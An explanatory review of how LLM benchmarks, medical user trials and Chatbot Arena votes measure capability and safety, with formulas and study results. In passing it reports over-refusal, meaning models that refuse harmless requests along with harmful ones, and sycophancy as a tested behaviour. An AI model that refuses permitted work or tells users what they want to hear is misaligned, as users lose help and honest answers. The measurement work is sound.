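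They then gave each model up to 1,000 questions per benchmark, without solved examples, and dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings looked unreliable. Four were saturated, meaning the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the scale. On the other four, three models that HELM had also tested ranked in a different order than in HELM, apparently because some failed to follow the answer format. One of these four was bAbI, a set of short puzzles. The prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a route such as "west north", and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52. Dropping such benchmarks is sensible, but it also removes some of the clearest effects of the test method, so the remaining 48 may understate how much format matters.

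For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If no models tie, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank first to fifth on one benchmark, and the top two and the bottom two each swap places on another. Four models have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8.

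Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models fairly consistently. Safety benchmarks with the same label were much less consistent, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near zero or negative. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was wider among models released from October 2024 onward (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so weak older models are not the cause.

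Desai and colleagues point out that low correlations between safety benchmarks don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad. Some of the labels are very broad. "Unsafe behaviour" includes both WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. There is little reason to expect a model's rank on one to predict its rank on the other. Under "bias", DiscrimEval tests whether a model treats groups differently, whereas part of the FtDA benchmark rewards different treatment where the context justifies it. The prompt the researchers list for FtDA tells models to answer as though they knew of no protected characteristics, which seems to work against the purpose of that part.

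Safety may be several different properties. Desai and colleagues compare it to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. The score adds up ratings of five signs, and the total is useful even though the signs need not rise and fall together. An average of several safety benchmarks could be useful in the same way, but a good result on one benchmark would be poor evidence of a good result on another.

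Outside summarization, two benchmarks with the same capability label correlated no more strongly on average than two with different labels. A model's rank on one reasoning benchmark, for example, predicted its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning benchmark.

### One trait or two

A ranking reduces each benchmark to one score per model, so the researchers also looked at individual answers. They used item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing. Its simplest formula resembles that of the Epoch index, but it gives a difficulty to each question instead of each benchmark and leaves out the slope:

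probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest in two ways. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They then used each version to predict the hidden answers.

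They measured the quality of the predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows how much AUC rose when the formula used a separate ability for each benchmark. A figure near zero means a single ability predicted the answers about as well.

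| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Ethics and any capability | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Unsafe behaviour and any capability | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Any two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

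This test covers the 37 benchmarks whose answers are right or wrong, and its results agree with the correlations. Treating abilities as separate helped slightly more for two reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

The testing conditions may have made reasoning and knowledge harder to tell apart. Models had at most five tokens for a multiple-choice answer, so a model that normally works through a law-school logic puzzle in writing had no room to do so. Of the eight reasoning benchmarks, only GSM8K had a prompt that invited a step-by-step solution. The MATH sample had only 30 problems, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The two categories might be easier to distinguish if models could show their work and were tested on larger samples.

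The clearest separation was between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of benchmark had an average correlation of −0.42. Researchers designed over-refusal benchmarks to detect this excess caution.

The gain of 0.062 could come from one trait rather than two, because the one-ability formula assumes that more of the trait always raises the score. If a single trait, caution, raises refusal scores and lowers over-refusal scores, the formula can't represent it and will predict badly. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason before comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they describe no such step for over-refusal. The correlation is some evidence that caution isn't the only trait involved, since a pure trade-off would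 bring it closer to −1, although random error would also weaken it. An evaluator needs to report both scores whether there is one trait or two.

### Same concept or same format

Several bias benchmarks give separate results for gender and race. Desai and colleagues found that results for different groups on the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than results for the same group on different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measure gender bias and racial bias, we would expect the opposite, with a model's gender result on one benchmark predicting its gender result on another better than it predicts its race result on the same benchmark.

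A model that stereotypes women may well stereotype ethnic minorities too, which would explain a high correlation within a benchmark but not the low correlation between benchmarks. No correlation can exceed 1, so a gap of 0.72 means different benchmarks for the same group correlated at 0.28 or less on average.

To compare the effects of concept and format directly, the researchers took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response with an LLM judge. They then ran a partial Mantel test, a regression in which each observation is a pair of benchmarks:

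correlation of the pair = constant + a × same format + b × same concept + error

"Same format" is 1 if the two benchmarks in a pair share a format and 0 otherwise, and "same concept" is coded the same way. Each benchmark appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent and an ordinary significance test would overstate significance. A Mantel test instead shuffles the benchmarks many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a coefficient as large as the observed one.

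With three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, both statistically significant. When the researchers reduced format to whether a benchmark used an LLM judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058, so sharing a concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

The second result rests on a thin comparison, because concept and format almost coincide in this sample. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use an LLM judge, and none of the eight reasoning or two comprehension benchmarks does. These 20 benchmarks form 190 pairs:

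| | Both use a judge, or neither does | Only one uses a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 65 pairs | 9 pairs |
| Different concepts | 26 pairs | 90 pairs |

All nine pairs in the top right cell include SGBench-mcq, the only refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions. Its ranking of the models was more like those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than those of the other refusal benchmarks. That could be a method effect, but picking one of two options is also a different act from refusing a request, and SGBench-mcq may be unusual for other reasons. Of the 26 pairs in the bottom left cell, 16 pair a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, and the rankings hardly distinguish one capability label from another.

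Desai and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the particular judge. They rescored four sets of prompts with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in place of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and the difference between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. The difference was larger among newer models (0.84) than among older ones (0.43). These checks make it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of one judge or one generation of models. They can't separate the effect of using an LLM judge from the effect of testing refusal. That would require reasoning benchmarks with an LLM judge and more refusal benchmarks without one.

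The result with three formats is somewhat firmer because the reasoning benchmarks include both multiple-choice and free-response questions. Even there, the rankings from multiple choice and exact matching overlapped a good deal, while the judged benchmarks formed a separate group. The study gives good reason to suspect a large format effect, but I would not treat 0.275 and 0.138 as general estimates of how much format and concept matter.

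### BBQ as a test of reading and reasoning

BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark of multiple-choice questions about short social situations. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The passage doesn't provide the answer, so the correct choice is "not answerable". Other questions include the information needed to answer them.

A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to detect that the passage doesn't contain the answer. A model that detects this will choose "not answerable" regardless of its gender stereotypes. Accuracy on BBQ should therefore rise as models get better at reading and reasoning, even if their stereotypes stay the same.

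Desai and colleagues had an earlier result to go on. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had analysed HELM's results and found that BBQ scores followed the same pattern as scores on mathematics and abstract puzzles. To test this on their own data, Desai and colleagues used a relabelling statistic:

relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks

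The vertical bars mean that the sign of each correlation is ignored. A positive result means that BBQ accuracy is more closely related to reasoning than to bias. The result was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. The same test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, gave clearly negative results against each of three capability labels, between −0.62 and −0.52, so the method doesn't move every safety benchmark into a capability group.

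DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, had a statistic of 0.14 in favour of knowledge, but for a different reason. It asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as education, age, race and gender, and it penalizes differences between groups. Its fairness scores tended to fall as knowledge rose, because a model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger differences.

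The safer conclusion from the statistic of 0.15 is that BBQ accuracy depends heavily on general capability, not that BBQ is a pure reasoning test. The other bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that even a moderate link between BBQ and capability would produce a positive value. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks also rank models in nearly the same way, so the statistic can't separate reasoning from general capability.

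BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release material for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A more capable successor could score higher on it without being any less biased, which is a problem for anyone who reads it as a measure of bias. BBQ also comes with a separate bias score, but developers report it less often.

A low WMDP score is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it has the knowledge and declines to share it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer.

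### A general factor or the size of the model

Some models are better than others at nearly everything, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this general ability from their correlations. They suggest that later studies subtract the main pattern shared by all the benchmarks and then check whether reasoning and knowledge separate in what remains.

Psychologists have long found such a pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, with an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations. In its simplest form, each test score is a sum:

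score = loading × factor + error

The loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor. With several factors, each has its own loading on each test.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied this approach to 591 models and 12 tests from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. A general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% for the equivalent factor in people. They had also expected four narrower abilities but found only one, a mixture of specialist knowledge and reading. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or just learned expertise.

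A factor this strong supports the assumption behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, that one ability can explain most benchmark results. But it leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, which could easily decide the order of two models with similar overall ability. The 591 models are also less independent than 591 people would be. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names and parameter counts, but models with different names can derive from the same original model.

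Burnell and colleagues concluded that LLM capabilities are "not monolithic", although Desai and colleagues cite them for the idea of a single dominant ability. In HELM's results for 29 models on 27 tasks, Burnell's team found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. The factors together explained 82% of the variation and correlated only moderately with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain with one general ability. The evidence is limited because there were hardly more models than tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

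*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) offers another explanation, that the general factor largely reflects model size. The thesis uses 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which made up 72% of the variation that all the factors explained. Parameter count alone could account for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

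Kearns therefore built size into what he calls the structured capabilities model. It starts by adjusting each task score for guessing and for the fact that scores level off near 100%. It then has two layers:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

adjusted score = sum of (loading × capability) + error specific to the task

Size affects the capabilities, which affect the scores. The remainder accounts for differences in ability between models of the same size, and the error term accounts for the quirks of a particular task, such as confusing wording. This version had three main factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. As models grew, simple counting and parsing improved first, and tasks such as detecting sarcasm improved later. Tracking objects through many steps improved mainly in the largest models.

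Adjusting the scores seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. When Kearns adjusted the scores but left size out, he got nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%) as when he included it. He instead concludes that including size shows the general factor to be "illusory".

Size also leaves much of the correlation between tasks unexplained. When Kearns removed the estimated effect of size from each score, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlation between mental tests in people. A better measure of scale than parameter count might remove more, since two models of the same size can learn from very different amounts of text. But even a perfect measure would not show that general ability is unreal. If larger models are better at most tasks, size may be a cause of their general ability, as training is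 a cause of an athlete's fitness.

In a more practical test, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to estimate how scores depended on those capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. He compared his predictions with those based on model size alone and those from an existing method that summarizes benchmark scores without allowing for task-specific error.

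| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Summary of benchmark scores | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of its advantage came from one task, which lists what a person did during a day and asks when they were free to visit a place. Both methods did far better than parameter count alone, so a model's scores on other tasks contain much information that its parameter count does not.

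## A medical test taken by models alone and by people using them

Desai and colleagues could not fully separate subject from format, but a randomized study of medical advice keeps the subject fixed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten medical cases to three LLMs and to 1,298 adults in the UK, most of whom had one of those LLMs to help them.

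Three doctors wrote the cases, which include gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain. They revised each case until they agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

Participants imagined that they had the symptoms. They chose the healthcare service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named every medical condition they considered relevant. The researchers marked the second answer correct if at least one of the conditions they named was on the doctors' list.

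The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3, and one with Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses, with at most two per person.

### The results with and without people

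To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of a case and the same two questions, 60 times per case. They also checked how often a model mentioned a relevant condition while chatting with a participant.

| Model | Alone: names a relevant condition | In conversation: mentions a relevant condition | Alone: picks the right service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
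| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with an average of 94.9% for the models alone. They chose the right service in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

The control group chose the right service about as often as the people with an LLM, but it was significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If a third of the people with an LLM named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group could use the internet as usual, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than no help at all.

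The gap is much smaller for the choice of service, partly because the models alone were not very good at it. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* collects earlier studies with similar results, in which LLMs averaged between 58% and 70% on such decisions and laypeople between 47% and 62%.

Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring rule, which doesn't penalise wrong guesses. A longer list is therefore more likely to include a correct answer, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when they worked alone, the rule favoured them. The rule can't explain why the control group did better than the people using LLMs, since the researchers asked both groups for the same kind of list.

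### Where the information was lost

The first loss occurred when users described their cases to the models. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points below the models' average when they had the full text. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case, and found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones case never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

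Small omissions could change the advice a participant received. Two participants described the bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of such a bleed, and a doctor would probably have asked about it.

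The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on a term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user provided more details.

The second loss was larger and came after the model replied. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of final answers contained one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants did little better than random picks from those suggestions would have done, as 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

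Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated this second step in a German experiment, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. They asked 600 laypeople how urgently a described patient needed care, showed them advice from software, and asked again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants couldn't leave anything out. ChatGPT's advice did not improve accuracy, which was 54.8% before people read it and 54.2% afterwards. With advice from Ada, an app built for assessing symptoms, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. This shows that people can benefit from software's advice, but not whether Ada helped more because its advice was more accurate or because it was easier to follow.

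### What exams and simulated users predicted

Developers usually test medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned the conditions in their cases. The questions came from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. For each of the 30 combinations of model and case, the researchers compared the model's exam score with the results of the people who had used it. The exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations, and higher than their score for choosing a service in 26. In several combinations, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

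The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they did not predict which cases users would struggle with. This is partly noise, since only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about the bleed around the brain. A score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of about 16 points. More questions might reveal a modest correlation, but they would not close a 60-point gap between exam scores and users' results.

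A second LLM can play the patient as a cheaper substitute for a user trial. In this study, GPT-4o was given a case, played a patient without medical knowledge, and consulted each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right service in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

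The simulation was a poor guide to which cases people would find hard. For choosing a service, a 10-point increase in simulated patients' scores from one case to another corresponded to an increase of only 2 to 3 points in real people's scores. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores showed no relationship. The margins of error are wide because each model had only ten cases.

Simulated patients can also be too helpful. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that in tests with a fixed script, the patient reveals the decisive facts whether or not the model asks for them. For two of its cases, the study therefore added a simulated patient that answers only the questions the model asks. This tests whether the model can conduct an interview, but not whether a real person would understand the questions and act on the advice.

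### Trials with newer models and other users

Participants in the Oxford study used their chatbots between August and October 2024, so its figures describe models that are now several generations old. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

Some later trials found large benefits, mostly among people with medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases. Students with an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with an LLM got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did. Medical students know which findings to report and can recognize a plausible diagnosis,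 the two steps at which the British participants lost information.

But training doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a pilot trial in which teams of students handled simulated emergencies. Access to an LLM made them neither faster nor more accurate, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios every team with an LLM chose a wrong answer. The observers suspected that the students wrote poor prompts and trusted the model too much.

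The results are more favourable for physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two trials. In one, by Goh and colleagues (2025), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues (2026), AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Physicians working with the model did not reliably beat the model alone in either trial. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each made 16 decisions about skin conditions with an LLM's help. The researchers had not warned them that some of its answers were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on false advice.

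The most relevant recent study of the general public is Google's *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026), in which 802 US adults used a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used an agent that gathers the patient's history, explains what to expect and lists questions for the doctor. Others used a plain chatbot built on the same LLM. The structured agent helped more. Because the study compared two chatbots, it can't show how much either one helped compared with using no chatbot. Being well prepared for a visit is also a different outcome from deciding correctly whether to call an ambulance.

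None of these trials repeats the Oxford design with laypeople and a leading 2026 model, so they don't show how much of the gap remains.

### One construct or two

If the scores of the models alone and of their users both measure medical ability, even imperfectly, they should at least rise and fall together. The exam scores and the users' results hardly did, but three models and ten cases are too few to show whether they measure the same thing. The models' own scores for naming conditions also varied too little to test this.

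The skills each test requires are better evidence of what it measures. A model working alone needs medical knowledge and the ability to read a tidy summary. When a person and a model work together, the person must also report the right symptoms, the model must ask about the missing ones, and the person must recognize the better suggestion. Adam Mahdi, a co-author of the Oxford study, said in the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". He treats the model's knowledge and the joint performance of model and user as two constructs, which seems right.

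Part of the difference also comes from the chatbots. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and a chatbot that doesn't ask lacks a skill that written exams don't test. Google's study supports this reading, because both of its chatbots ran on the same LLM, so the structured agent's advantage came from how it conducted the conversation. Joint performance may also be more than one thing, since Barr found no significant correlation between clinicians' and participants' ratings.

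For someone deciding whether to offer a chatbot to the public, the most useful comparison is between people who have it and people who don't. The physicians' trials show why the model's score alone can't replace that comparison. AI helped the physicians, even though physicians using it did not reliably beat the model alone. Trials with people have weaknesses too. The participants in the Oxford study were not ill, earned £2.25 each and read a written description of their symptoms. Real patients have more reason to be careful, but they may be frightened and have no text to copy from.

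### The same questions with and without options

A much smaller change in method, with no people involved, can also change scores. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the options from multiple-choice questions. The model wrote its own answer, and a second LLM checked whether it meant the same as the answer in the key. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models, and the best model scored about 60%.

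Blind guessing explains only part of this. A model that can produce 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 70% on the multiple-choice version. Without the options, its score would fall by only 14%, to 60%. The options also contain clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone, and it reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%.

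To find out which method was more accurate, they used difficult problems from MATH, because a program can check those answers reliably. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Multiple choice had a π of only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve unaided. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a very small model as the checker. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.72 when judging answers without the key and 0.98 with it.

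Rankings also changed when models had to write their own answers. Several commercial chat models moved up, and some open models moved down. These results apply only to questions that make sense without answer options and have a single correct answer. Filtering for such questions left 126 of 198 on GPQA Diamond and removed many law, psychology and history questions from MMLU-Pro.

In *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Their test required the model to answer with a letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first tried a similar test on one asthma case with other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency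 care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 attempts with the lettered options and in all 25 with free response, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Free response isn't always more accurate, though, particularly when someone has to convert the reply into a category.

When the researchers ran all 60 of the original study's basic cases on six models, the advantage of free text disappeared. Accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt, 78.7% when the models answered a patient-style message freely, and 84.4% when they had to answer the same message by choosing a letter. On the four clear emergencies, the models appeared to underestimate the urgency in 17% of answers to the original prompt and 50% of the free-text answers. In all of those free-text underestimates, the model had recommended same-day care. The scale had no such option,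 so the LLM graders recorded the replies as "within 24–48 hours".

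## Chatbot Arena: what a pairwise vote measures

Unlike the medical cases in the Oxford study, Arena prompts come with no answer key. The visitor who writes the prompt also judges the two anonymous replies. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the visitor can vote for one reply, call a tie, mark both as bad, or continue the conversation until one model seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

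### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each LLM a strength and finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(strength of B − strength of A))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. Two models can be compared without having faced each other, as long as other opponents link them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model.

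Only the differences between strengths matter, so an evaluator can choose any convenient scale. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, follow the convention of the Elo ratings used in chess:

rating = 1,000 + 400 × strength ÷ ln(10)

A lead of 400 points then corresponds to odds of ten to one. Smaller leads translate into votes as follows:

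| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 30 | 54.3% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

On this scale, Claude Opus 5.5's 27-point lead over MiMo-V2.6-Pro in October's ranking means that voters would prefer Claude in about 54 of 100 comparisons between the two.

Giving each model one strength also forces all the models into a single order. If A writes better code and B writes better poems, their ratings depend on how many visitors ask for code. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Meta's Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another GPT-4 model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on film recommendations. On a site whose visitors mostly wanted film recommendations, the two models' ratings would be nearly equal.

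### The case for votes

Visitors write new prompts every day, so a developer can't train a model on the exact questions in advance. The prompts are also far more varied than those in most benchmarks. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. Voters can also reward qualities that exact matching misses, such as tact, humor, or an explanation at the right level.

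To test the quality of the votes, the researchers had graduate students at Berkeley judge a random sample of comparisons, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. The Arena voters agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. This is good agreement, given that such judgements often have no correct answer.

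Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Arena voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b 81.2% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. Those rates correspond to a lead of about 250 rating points among voters and between 330 and 370 among the experts. If the pattern holds for other models, a ranking based on quick votes understates how much models differ in accuracy.

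The voters are not a random sample of the public. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and warned that prompts from a chat website may not resemble professional use.

### Controlling for style

In August 2024, Arena's researchers tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

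probability that A beats B = S(strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style weight × style difference))

S is again the S-shaped curve. The style differences are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates the style weights and the strengths together, so a model that wins partly because its answers are long receives a lower strength than it would without the style terms.

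For length, the researchers divided the difference between the two answers by their combined length:

length difference = (tokens in A − tokens in B) ÷ (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Two answers that differ by 20 tokens give 0.02 if they are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 if they are 40 and 20. This makes sense because a reader would hardly notice the difference between the longer answers.

With style control, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on difficult prompts. Of the style features, length had by far the largest weight. Arena's public data for July 2026 still include both raw and style-controlled rankings, overall and for French.

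A style weight is easier to interpret as a share of votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. If two models are otherwise equal, this changes even odds to 1.19 to 1. The model with more bold text then gets 1.19 ÷ 2.19, or 54.3%, of the votes, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.19), or about 30 points.

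### What wins votes on Compar:IA

Compar:IA is a voting site run by the French government, and Zilinskas works there. The study uses 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner and compares 116 models. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when a response had one standard deviation more of each kind of formatting. The estimates in every column also control for which models were competing.

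| Feature | On its own | With the other four features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Most of the figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to appear together. A long answer usually has more headers and bold text than a short one, so when a calculation includes only bold text, the result includes part of the effect of the other features. The model in the last column uses the 127,092 votes for which all the measurements were available. In that model, greater length raised the odds by 8.3%. A varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within a moving 50-word window, raised them by 16.8%, more than any kind of formatting.

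Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. It raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several, while the effect of vocabulary hardly changed. People may rely on formatting more when they have little else to judge by. The difference could also arise because visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or be less satisfied with the first answers.

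### Does the adjusted ranking measure capability better?

On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Finding the adjusted order more believable, as many people would, is weak evidence that it is more accurate, because that impression rests on what they already thought of the two models.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that involve no votes. If style control removed a distortion and left the effect of capability intact, the adjusted rankings should agree with the benchmarks more closely than the raw ranking does. The table gives the rank correlations.

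| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
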